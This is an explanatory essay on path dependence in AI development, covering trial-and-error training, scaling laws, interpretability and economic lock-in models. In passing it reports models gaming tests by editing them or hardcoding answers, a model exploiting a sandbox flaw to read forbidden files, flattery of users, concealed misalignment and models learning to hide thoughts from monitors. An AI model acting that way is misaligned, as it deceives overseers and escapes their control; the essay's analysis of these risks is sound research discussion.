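# Path dependence in AI development: whether trial-and-error progress can be steered before models are understood

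## How AI models are developed, and what path dependence means

A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the merits of the options. In AI development, the options are techniques, meaning reusable choices in building a model, such as its architecture, its training method or the way it reasons. Developers find most improvements by trial and error, keeping the changes that score better, often without knowing why they work. A technique that succeeds early then attracts investment in hardware, software and skills, which may make it hard to replace even if a rival turns out to be safer or easier to understand. Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is and whether anyone can steer AI development before understanding the models it produces.

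### From architecture to release

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Developers set up a training process that adjusts the parameters automatically, rather than writing them by hand. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei repeats a remark by Chris Olah, a fellow founder of the AI company Anthropic, that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers pick the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the model's internal mechanisms emerge from those choices, much as a gardener picks the species, light, water and trellis but not the exact shape of the plant.

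The leading companies describe only in outline how they develop their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the training data in a few sentences, as public web text, other public and private datasets, and text that other models wrote. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) gives a much fuller account of a model whose parameters the company Reflection lets anyone download for free.

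The architecture determines how the parameters combine. Most current language models use some version of the Transformer, a design from 2017 in which each layer lets a token draw on information from the tokens before it. Beam has 52 layers and 501.3 billion parameters. In most layers, a router sends each token to 8 of 256 sub-networks, or "experts", so only 23.4 billion parameters are used for a given token. People chose these numbers, but not what each expert would handle.

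The team based some of its choices on calculation. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and if *n* outputs are independent and of equal size, the total grows as √*n*. The engineers therefore divided the total by √*n* to keep its size steady regardless of the model's depth. This is a small case of deliberate design, which means using an understanding of how a model works to decide how to build it, though here the engineers understood the size of the signals and not their meaning. The team settled another choice by experiment. Removing certain parameters from the attention mechanism would have strictly limited values that can otherwise grow too large, but in tests the model handled long texts worse without those parameters, so the team kept them.

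Pretraining comes next. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to give the actual next tokens a higher probability. The average error is called the loss, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. Reflection's team chose the text, 23.8 trillion tokens that were about 35% English web pages, 35% code and 24% science and mathematics. The model picked up grammar, facts and skills because they help with prediction, without anyone listing them. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes most other methods in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes out of this one "much simpler and less interpretable process".

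Frontier models now also go through midtraining, a stage of training on more carefully selected material, such as code repositories and worked problems. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) observe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that companies have published little about their midtraining methods.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the steps that led to a good score more probable. Reflection's model Beam made over 100 million attempts in four weeks, drawing on a pool of nearly a million tasks. People chose the tasks and the scoring rule, but Beam found its own methods. Some were welcome. For example, its score on a web-browsing benchmark rose from 50.1 to 57.9 over a stretch of training that contained no browsing tasks. Other methods were cheats. A model can pass a programming test by editing the test or writing the expected answer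 into the code, and Reflection's team kept updating its rules during the run as Beam found new tricks.

Models that learn this way usually write out a chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. For example, a model multiplying 17 by 24 may write "340 + 68" before it gives 408. The team scanned Beam's chain of thought for signs of an intention to cheat, but did not directly train Beam to avoid showing them. A model's monitorability is how well an observer can tell what it is doing from its chain of thought, its actions or its internal activity.

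Developers have to test a model to find out how it behaves. In Reflection's own tests, Beam refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Anthropic trained its model to act on the values set out in a written constitution, but still had to measure how it behaved. The model did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 on an overall measure of misaligned behaviour. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment for such tests, to read files it should not have reached.

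Releasing a model determines who may use it but does not change what it has learned. For example, Anthropic released one set of parameters in two forms. Fable 5.1, for the public, has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has some of those safeguards relaxed.

### Trial and error as a procedure

"Trial and error" may suggest tinkering, but in a well-run laboratory it is a strict procedure. Reflection's team tested every proposed change to pretraining on a "scaling ladder", a series of models from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. The engineers first trained the unchanged recipe at each size and fitted a curve to its loss:

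$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here *C* is the amount of computation, *a* is positive, *b* is negative (so loss falls as computation grows), and *c* is the loss that would remain however much computation they spent. They then trained the changed recipe and asked how much computation the old one would have needed to do equally well. The ratio is the change's compute efficiency:

$$CE = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L-c}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

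A value of 1.2 means that the old recipe would have needed 20% more computation to reach the same loss. The team treated differences below 5% as noise, and kept a change if it helped reliably across model sizes without hurting stability or test scores. An engineer can apply this rule without knowing why a change works, and advocates of deliberate design object to that.

The order in which changes are tested can already matter here, on a small scale. From time to time the team combined many proposals into a new baseline, which later candidates had to beat. A change that would have improved an earlier baseline may not improve a later one if the changes added in between have the same effect or combine badly with it.

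### What scaling laws predict

The fitted curve is a scaling law, a regular relation between a model's loss and the parameters, data or computation used to produce it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) traces the name to a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. Such laws predict loss well. Beam's final loss matched the prediction, and the curve held over four orders of magnitude of computation.

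Particular abilities are harder to forecast than a model's overall skill at predicting text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the other 28, as models got better at predicting text, performance worsened, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better. Lourie and colleagues allow that better methods may solve some of these problems. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of abilities that appear abruptly with scale, describes work that found these abilities harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable.

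Reinforcement learning widens the gap between pretraining loss and ability. Jared Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage at all. Ben Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Singhal and colleagues similarly found that quick tests on a pretrained model did not reliably predict how it would perform after the later stages, so they gave the model a short, fixed amount of further training before judging each midtraining recipe. If ability is this loosely tied to loss, dispositions such as honesty or a readiness to cheat are surely no easier to predict from the loss curve.

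Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. In Amodei's example, a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Internal activity representing Dallas triggers activity representing Texas, which together with activity representing "capital" triggers Austin. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million concepts like these in one medium-sized commercial model, but suspected that even a small model might contain a billion.

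### Path dependence in a field and in a training run

Suppose two architectures are equally good, and one of them gets fast chip software a year earlier because a large company happened to be using it. More researchers adopt it, they write more tools for it, and it becomes more useful to the next researcher. Economists call this increasing returns. It can end in lock-in, a state in which switching to the rival costs more than any single adopter would gain from it. A laboratory might then stay with the Transformer even if all laboratories would do better by moving together. (Economic models give exact conditions for this.)

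Continued use of a popular technique does not by itself prove lock-in, since the technique may simply be the best one. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* illustrates how hard it is to tell the two apart. It arranges the techniques behind today's chatbots as an evolutionary tree, from the neural networks of the 1950s through deep learning and the Transformer to chain of thought in 2024. It argues that the leading companies will not risk a new paradigm while larger models of the present kind keep getting better, which looks like lock-in. But it also predicts that if progress stalled, the companies would spend only a few months confused before one of the existing proposals broke through. On that view, the companies are committed to current techniques, but only as long as those techniques keep producing better models.

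Machine learning researchers also use "path dependence" on a much smaller scale. The LessWrong post *path dependence in ml inductive biases* defines it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its own training. Each training run starts from random parameters and uses its data in a shuffled order, both determined by a number called the seed. If one seed produced an honest model and another a deceptive one, path dependence within training would be strong. The post takes no firm position on how strong the effect is, but describes strong path dependence as partly good news because checks and corrections made early in a run would be more likely to last.

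Researchers can't replay the history of AI with different early accidents, but with enough chips they can repeat a model's training. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 pretraining runs across five model sizes and finds highly consistent training dynamics, with a few outliers. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model varied with a standard deviation of only about 0.008 when both the initial parameters and the data order were changed. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines which kinds of text matter at each stage of training and finds that the broad pattern holds across random seeds, except in one run where training failed.

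One exception is *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which reports on small models trained briefly on artificial languages before natural ones. With identical settings, the extra step made some runs learn more efficiently and others less. All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than Beam, and mostly from measures of loss and learning rather than of the worrying dispositions described in the LessWrong post. It supports the view that average performance depends little on the seed, but provides much less evidence about character.

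The order of the training stages seems to matter more than the seed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the OctoThinker experiment, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, but failed entirely on Meta's Llama. The guide attributes the difference to midtraining. Qwen had been trained on a great deal of worked reasoning, so it already showed some self-correcting behavior that reinforcement learning could strengthen. A researcher who had tried the recipe only on Llama could reasonably have dropped it, and in this way an accident in one model's training can begin to affect what a whole field believes.

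Still, a field can be path-dependent without its individual training runs being so. Even if every random seed yielded the same Transformer, researchers might have settled on Transformers because of what happened to come first. From here on, "path dependence" refers to path dependence in the field.

### Three meanings of steering

Amodei wrote that the progress of AI is inexorable but that people can change the order in which they build things: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Steering here means deliberately changing which techniques people develop, in what order, or how fast. Someone may think one of these is possible and the others are hopeless.

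The choice of techniques is the clearest example of how developers could steer progress. They could, for example, favour models that reason in readable text over models with recurrent depth. Models with recurrent depth run their layers repeatedly before writing the next word, so they leave more of their reasoning unwritten.

Steering the order of AI development means trying to get some advances before others. Amodei wants interpretability to mature before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, and describes the two as in a race. The general policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is called differential technological development, and people can pursue it without agreeing on which architecture is best.

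Steering the speed of development, or pacing, means slowing gains in capability so that understanding and safeguards can catch up. Amodei's bus metaphor suggests that this isn't possible, yet the same essay proposes that democracies with a lead of a year or two could "spend" part of it on strengthening interpretability, which amounts to slowing down. Pachocki has since proposed common limits for AI companies, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models.

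In practice the three are hard to separate. A limit on pretraining loss is meant to control the speed of development, but Lorica relays a warning from Anthropic that it would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, a stage with its own alignment problems. The limit would then also change which techniques the field invests in.

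## The argument that progress without interpretability is trial and error

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (November 2019), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes the opinions of Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. In Hubinger's account, machine learning researchers mostly try techniques on benchmarks to see what works, and Olah wanted them to practise deliberate design instead, starting from an understanding of their models. Olah commented under the post that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views" and gave colleagues much of the credit for the ideas.

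Olah compared the field to people who build bridges by piling up wood. Someone who has never seen a bridge built another way may not realise the danger in building a bigger one. After watching an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they would notice at once if the next bridge had no such analysis. The comparison is about the standards a profession expects of itself, so it does not depend on how often poorly understood bridges have collapsed.

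Olah hoped that the field would change direction, with a large share of researchers cataloguing the mechanisms inside existing models rather than building new ones. Some would switch from other AI research because this work needs little computing power and offers plenty of easy discoveries. Others would come from neuroscience and systems biology, where researchers already trace circuits and pathways in systems that nobody designed.

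Other writers have since added to the case. Put together, their claims form an argument in five steps:

1. Developers cannot predict from a model's internals what a change to its design or training will do.
2. They therefore look for improvements by testing variants.
3. Such a search stays close to what already works and takes account only of what people measure.
4. Techniques that win early therefore become entrenched, while properties that nobody measures, which may include safety, drift.
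5. Interpretability would let developers design models deliberately and choose from a wider range of techniques.

One step of the argument can be false while others are true. For example, developers might search blindly without any technique becoming entrenched, or techniques might become entrenched even if interpretability couldn't help developers replace them.

### How far developers can predict the effect of a change

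When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it picks certain words or occasionally makes a mistake. Amodei concludes from such cases that developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour, and so struggle to rule it out.

Thomas McGrath, a co-founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a similar complaint about training in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). He grants that scaling laws forecast results at the coarsest level, but describes everything finer as guess-and-check, in which developers can only hope that their evaluations catch whatever matters. He borrows a distinction from control theory between open-loop systems, which follow settings chosen in advance, like a toaster on a timer, and closed-loop systems, which measure their results and correct themselves, like a thermostat. He considers training mostly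 open-loop because developers only find out afterwards what a model has learned.

Training is not always that blind. Reflection's engineers watched Beam during reinforcement learning and changed the rules when it found new ways to cheat, which is a kind of closed loop. But they were reacting to behaviour that had already appeared. McGrath wants tools that show what a model is about to learn from each piece of training data. His example is a text that does simple arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. If developers had labels for the parts of the model that each update would change, they could in principle keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate voice.

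McGrath also reworks Amodei's image of AI progress as a bus that people can steer but not stop. In his version, the passengers steer once every few hours, using a badly connected wheel and a fogged-up rear-view mirror. But Amodei's bus stands for the whole technology, including how people use it and introduce it to society, while McGrath's stands for a training run. A company or government can decide to fund interpretability first, or to delay a risky technique, without knowing how any model works inside. People can therefore steer the field without understanding models, but they will be poorly informed about where a given decision will lead.

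That ignorance persists. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) lists anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment among the things Anthropic now needs from interpretability. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff scrambled to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, and its leaders spoke several times with Goodfire. OpenAI has since brought in Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). A developer that struggles to explain an incident afterward could hardly have predicted it from the model's internals.

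In *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022), Holden Karnofsky uses the phrase "black-box trial-and-error" for the training of a single model, in which the algorithm favours parameters that score well. The model gets better at its tasks while the people in charge can make little sense of how. Trial and error also happens at a broader level, when researchers choose between training recipes by their scores. Understanding could improve at one level and not the other. For example, McGrath's tools might help researchers see what a model is learning during a run without helping them decide which architecture to try next.

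In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that people in most technical fields try designs, see what goes wrong and try again. Even an AI company with an excellent theory of its models would still run tests, but it would learn more from a failure, because knowing why one variant failed helps a team decide what to try next. Trial and error may also look more efficient than it is. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, argued in a comment on Hubinger's post that putting things together at random doesn't really work well in AI, and that people think otherwise because they never see all the attempts that fail.

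Automation is reducing the human work those attempts require. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the company's model Claude ran the loop by itself, searching the literature, proposing methods and training models. It tackled ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and privacy violations, and for all ten it found fixes that improved the benchmark scores without degrading capabilities. A developer who can test many variants has less need to know in advance which will work, so this weakens the practical case for understanding models, but only for failures that a benchmark can detect.

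### What testing can miss

Before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that turned out to flatter its users, its expert testers said the model felt "off". Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* suggests that interpretability tools might have traced their unease to a specific change in the model. Without such tools, the testers had only an impression to weigh against the model's scores.

OpenAI's general answer to such problems is to release models in stages and learn from what happens. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that OpenAI once pictured artificial general intelligence arriving at a single moment, so it initially held back GPT-2. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. It adds that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

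Trial and error worked fairly well in a 2026 case, without requiring anyone to understand the model's internals. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions instead of single ones. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed.

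Iteration of this kind depends on people noticing failures and being able to recover from them. Wentworth describes several ways this can go wrong. A correction can hide the problem, as when a software executive rewards programmers for reducing the error messages on a dashboard and may end up with programs that fail silently. Wentworth thinks training a model on human approval has the same effect, because it removes the faults people notice and favours the ones they systematically overlook. People may also fail to ask the right question. An AI might design a cheap fusion generator that works as its user hoped, and the user might never ask whether someone could turn it into a bomb. Finally, some harms, like those of leaded petrol, take decades to show.

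Wentworth also borrows an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work. But there is no such test for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, so the helper needs to understand why their help would lead to a good decision.

Tests may also fail to distinguish a capable model's good behaviour from skilful concealment. Karnofsky names this problem after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who hid his doping well enough to seem clean. Even sincere good behaviour might not last once AI systems had the opportunity to take control, and nobody can safely create that situation to test this.

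These examples show how iteration could fail, but not how often it will. Wentworth's essay mostly advises researchers on where to work. He reasons that if iteration succeeds, people probably survive anyway, so researchers should prepare for the cases in which it fails. One can accept that advice and still think such cases unlikely. With OpenAI's long-running model, iteration failed only in part, since the tests missed the model's failures but people watching it noticed them. The episode is limited as evidence because OpenAI could count only the misbehaviour that it or its monitor detected.

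None of these writers offers much evidence for the other half of the third premise, that trial and error stays close to existing techniques. The claim is plausible because adjusting a method that works usually takes less effort than developing a new one, but a team working by trial and error can still try something radical.

### Entrenchment and drift

Academic careers could help keep a field attached to its techniques. Hubinger writes that machine learning conferences judged papers mainly by whether they set a benchmark record, and that jobs, promotion and tenure depended on those papers. Spending two years explaining an existing model was therefore riskier for a researcher's career than slightly improving its score. Olah founded a journal, *Distill*, partly to change that.

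People also build on whatever has just worked. While being evaluated on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, OpenAI's long-running model found a better schedule for shrinking the adjustments made towards the end of training. After it published the method, six successive record entries cited it and lowered the record from 3,030 steps to 2,890. One of those entries came from another AI, Anthropic's Opus 4.7. An early success had become part of later entrants' starting point, but this falls well short of lock-in, because the method did help and any entrant could easily have dropped it.

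AI researchers have clung to favored methods before, but eventually switched. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton, describes several cases. Most computer chess researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract in a 1970s competition, but took decades to dominate the wider study of language. Sutton attributes the delays partly to researchers' psychological commitment to one approach. They eventually switched because cheaper computing made the new methods perform much better. A technique that was safer but performed no better would not have that advantage to persuade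 them.

Drift is a separate matter, and it is easier to assess with a little algebra. Suppose that each change developers might try has some effect Δ*S* on a measured score and some effect Δ*U* on an unmeasured property, such as honesty. If both effects average zero across all possible changes, and the relation between them is roughly linear, then a change that raises the score by Δ*S* will on average alter honesty by

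$$E[\Delta U \mid \Delta S] = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_U}{\sigma_S}\,\Delta S$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two effects, and *σ<sub>U</sub>* and *σ<sub>S</sub>* are their standard deviations. Animal breeders use a similar relation to forecast the side effects of selecting for one trait. If *ρ* is positive, honesty improves as a by-product. If it is negative, progress on the score tends to cost honesty. If it is zero and the changes are independent, honesty wanders at random, and after *n* changes it has typically moved by about *σ<sub>U</sub>*√*n* in one direction or the other.

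So trial and error does not inherently make models less safe, and the evidence about the sign of *ρ* is mixed. Olah found that a better image classifier, InceptionV1, contained clearer and more interpretable concepts than the older AlexNet. He suspected that weak models rely on muddled concepts because they have no room for the proper ones, though he expected the trend to reverse around human-level performance, as concepts became more alien. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. That is only weak evidence against drift, because companies train and test their models for alignment. However, Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so in this respect a gain in ability has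 made a model harder to monitor.

### Whether understanding would lead to better designs

Sutton's history is also the best-known argument against designing models deliberately. Methods that search or learn with ever more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human insight. He concludes that people should stop looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds, because those contents are endlessly complex. If he is right, researchers who design models around concepts they understand are repeating the chess programmers' mistake.

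McGrath replies that Goodfire does not intend to write networks by hand or build in human rules of thumb. Models would still learn from data, and developers would use interpretability tools, which also improve with more computation, to select which lessons the models keep. This answers Sutton's point about computation better than his point about the contents of minds. Developers need labels in human language to select lessons, and "talks like a pirate" is the sort of simple idea that Sutton distrusts. McGrath's approach does allow for models being more complicated than their labels. He warns that if developers merely block the part of an update that teaches a model to talk like a pirate, the model will learn it another way, so he looks for methods that don't work against the training process.

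Sutton's examples all compare systems by performance, and his essay does not discuss whether developers could predict how the winning systems would fail. Deliberate design might produce models that perform worse but are safer. Companies that compete on performance would then have little reason to adopt it.

It is also uncertain whether anyone can understand a large model well enough. Olah thought it possible to translate a whole neural network into code that people could read, though the code might be as long as the core of the Linux operating system. Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post about a year later, saw too little public evidence for such confidence. Olah's team had made progress by inspecting every neuron and weight by hand, and Filan did not expect that to work for much larger models.

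Two leading teams have since chosen less ambitious goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, made in part because its safety work now needs help from interpretability within months.

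Partial understanding may be enough for some purposes. Karnofsky distinguishes basic mind-reading, such as detecting that a model is being deceptive, from tracing its thoughts in detail or rewriting them. In 2022 he estimated a roughly 50% chance of achieving the basic kind if AI was less than a decade from transforming the world. Amodei said Anthropic's goal was interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But being able to detect a problem doesn't mean knowing how to design a model without it.

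Using interpretability during training could also make it unreliable as a test. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) describes the usual fear that if developers penalise the bad thoughts a tool detects, the model will learn to have them where the tool can't detect them. McGrath suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. He admits that such solutions are hypothetical, and that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so they could miss the same things. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) defends research on the question while leaving open whether developers should use the results on frontier models.

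If interpretability led to better designs, it would probably also speed up AI. Olah accepted this but thought the benefits were greater. Hubinger explains that Olah's reasoning depends on whether deliberate design can beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program searches for good network structures. If it can, AI advances faster, but the field also moves towards methods that make alignment easier. If it can't, interpretability doesn't speed up AI and is still useful for checking models.

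A commenter, Raemon, was wary of the argument's neatness and suggested that opaque methods might never produce general intelligence, while a moderate amount of understanding might be enough to produce it but too little to make it safe. Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search. Opaque methods have since advanced a long way without such understanding, which favours Hubinger's view. For example, OpenAI's long-running model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Shah objected more generally that Raemon's story needs more assumptions than the simple idea that people who understand a system are better at making it do what they want. He conceded that this idea would be a worse guide if AI progress came in a sudden jump.

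Olah argued in the thread that trial and error was so far ahead of principled design that interpretability would be useful in other ways well before it accelerated capabilities. He said he would be more cautious if that changed, and it may now be changing. McGrath promises models that learn from fewer examples and a "dramatically better return to scale", which would improve capability as well as control.

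Most of the five premises are claims of fact. Developers do work by testing variants, but how much they can predict is a matter of degree. Only evidence can show whether early winners become hard to displace or whether higher scores come at the expense of safety. The history of technologies, including AI, can show whether inferior techniques have kept a lead they gained by chance. Controlled comparisons can show whether today's standard techniques beat their rivals when both get the same resources. To test the premise about deliberate design, researchers can compare the results of developers who use interpretability with those of equally well-funded developers who just try more variants.

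## Economic models of how a technique gets locked in

The economist Brian Arthur developed the best-known model of lock-in in the early 1980s. Economists already knew that a market with increasing returns could settle on any of several outcomes, but they had no good way to study which one it would reach. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and the drivers don't care which side of the road they use. Soon everyone will drive on the same side, but which side could depend on something as minor as a dog running into the road. Arthur modeled such small events as chance and followed people's choices one by one. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute where he wrote the paper, the argument was so unorthodox that it took six years and 14 rewrites before a journal published it as *Competing Technologies,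 Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

### Arthur's model in numbers

Two techniques, A and B, do the same job. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and each must pick a technique at once and keep it for good. Half of them are R-types, who prefer A, and half are S-types, who prefer B. Each technique also becomes more useful as more people adopt it. If *n<sub>A</sub>* and *n<sub>B</sub>* are the numbers who have already chosen A and B, the payoffs might be:

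| | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + 0.1*n<sub>A</sub>* | 8 + 0.1*n<sub>B</sub>* |
| S-type | 8 + 0.1*n<sub>A</sub>* | 10 + 0.1*n<sub>B</sub>* |

Only A's lead matters for the choice. If the lead is *d* = *n<sub>A</sub>* − *n<sub>B</sub>*, an S-type who picks A instead of B gains

$$(8 + 0.1n_A) - (10 + 0.1n_B) = 0.1d - 2$$

An S-type's gain from choosing A over B is negative at first, so S-types choose B, R-types choose A, and A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, as if decided by a coin toss. Once A leads by more than 20, the gain is positive, so every later adopter chooses A and the lead keeps growing. The same happens in reverse if B gets more than 20 ahead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a short mathematical guide, describes each threshold as an absorbing barrier, a point of no return.

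The mathematics of coin-tossing games gives the odds. If an S-type who is indifferent sticks with B, and an indifferent R-type with A, the barriers are at leads of 21, and it takes 441 adopters on average to reach one of them. Until then, the probability that A will win is

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{d + 21}{42}$$

So A has a 50% chance of taking over at the start, and a 74% chance once it has a lead of ten. An observer who knew everyone's preferences and payoffs, but not the order of arrival, could be sure that one technique would take over but couldn't predict which.

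This result requires increasing returns. If the number of earlier adopters made no difference, A and B would each end up with about half the market. The same would happen if popularity made a technique less attractive, as with hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive once people have dammed the best sites. Arthur also points out that even with increasing returns, both techniques may survive if the benefits of further adoption eventually level off.

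Chance also matters less when one technique suits more people. Suppose that 55% of adopters are R-types, so that A is the better choice for most of them. A then wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + (0.45/0.55)^{21}} \approx 0.985$$

But if each earlier adopter adds 1 to the payoff instead of 0.1, a lead of three is enough for lock-in, and A's probability of winning drops to about 65%. Whether a field adopts the better technique therefore depends on how strong the increasing returns are compared with people's own preferences between techniques. Arthur's model can't show how strong those returns are in AI.

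### The price of changing the outcome

A government or foundation that wants to keep B in use could pay R-types to choose it. Each payment would have to exceed 2 + 0.1*d, which is just over 2 when neither technique is ahead, just over 4.1 when A leads by 21, and just over 12 when A leads by 100. S-types cost less to persuade because they already like B. Just over 0.1 is enough at a lead of 21, but it takes more than 8 at a lead of 100. A small subsidy can therefore decide a close contest or even reverse a very recent lock-in, but later it has no effect. Arthur advises a government with a clear favourite to tilt the process towards it at the outset. Keeping two rivals in balance is harder, because a subsidy large enough to help the one that is behind may drive out the other.

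In the example so far, neither technique is better overall. Arthur's 1989 paper contains another in which everybody has the same preferences and the worse technique wins without any help from chance. Margolis and Liebowitz (1997), in *An Overview of Path Dependence*, reprint the payoffs, some of which are:

| Earlier adopters of the technique | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
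| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 34 |

The first person to arrive chooses A because it gives a return of 10, compared with 4 for B. Each adoption makes A better for the next person, so later arrivals choose it too. After 100 adoptions A gives only 20, although B would have given 34 had it been adopted as often.

If the payoffs rise in steps of ten adopters, a sponsor could correct this mistake at the beginning by paying B's first ten adopters a little over 6 each and the next ten a little over 3 each, or about 90 in all. After that, B would need no more than token payments until it overtook A. If the sponsor waits until 100 people have adopted A, newcomers can get 20 from A, and making up the difference for B's first 60 adopters costs about 510.

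### When nobody knows which technique is better

Arthur's adopters know exactly what they will get from each technique, whereas AI researchers usually have to find out. *Tortoises and Hares* (Cowan, 1991) models a similar choice, in which nobody knows at first how good the techniques are and the only way to learn about one is to use it. Each use also improves the technique.

A simple calculation, leaving out the improvement, shows how bad luck can eliminate the better technique. Suppose a laboratory knows that technique A works on half of its projects. Technique B is new, and is equally likely to be good, working on 70% of projects, or bad, working on 30%. The laboratory always uses whichever looks better, and chooses B if they are tied. If its first project with B fails, the probability that B is good drops to 30% and B's expected success rate to 42%, so the laboratory goes back to A. It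 then learns nothing more about B and has no reason to return. A run of failures after early successes can have the same result. If B is good, the laboratory still abandons it with a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

A more patient laboratory, which kept trying B until B's failures outnumbered its successes by three, would abandon a good B only about 8% of the time, though it would also waste more projects on a bad B. Cowan similarly concludes that a central authority that controls every choice can raise the expected value of the whole sequence, because it takes account of what later users will learn from each trial. But one technique still comes to dominate, and it may not be the best.

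Cowan's thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, adds evidence from simulations that stronger learning effects bring lock-in sooner and make an inferior technique more likely to win. Its case study is the light-water nuclear reactor.

The two models imply different remedies. Arthur's adopters in the second example would all gain by coordinating, since the information they need already exists. In Cowan's model, even perfect coordination can fail, but cheaper or more informative trials help. AI has an advantage over nuclear power because developers can test a change on a series of small models before risking a large one. Interpretability might help further if it could show why a trial failed. In the OctoThinker experiment, a reinforcement learning recipe worked on Qwen and failed on Llama. The likely cause was Llama's earlier training, and someone who understood this would not have blamed the recipe.

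### Increasing returns in AI

Several things in AI could correspond to the 0.1 in Arthur's table. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) discusses most of them, starting with software. Nearly all neural networks learn by backpropagation, a procedure that works out how each parameter contributed to the model's error. The main deep learning libraries are essentially tools for doing this automatically, so they are much less useful to a researcher who wants to train a network in some other way.

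Chips have a similar effect, which the AI researcher Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery. Spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons respond only when their inputs change, use much less energy than ordinary ones. Researchers have known about them since the 1990s, but Fishman and Hancox-Li say these networks never caught on, largely because they are hard to run on standard hardware.

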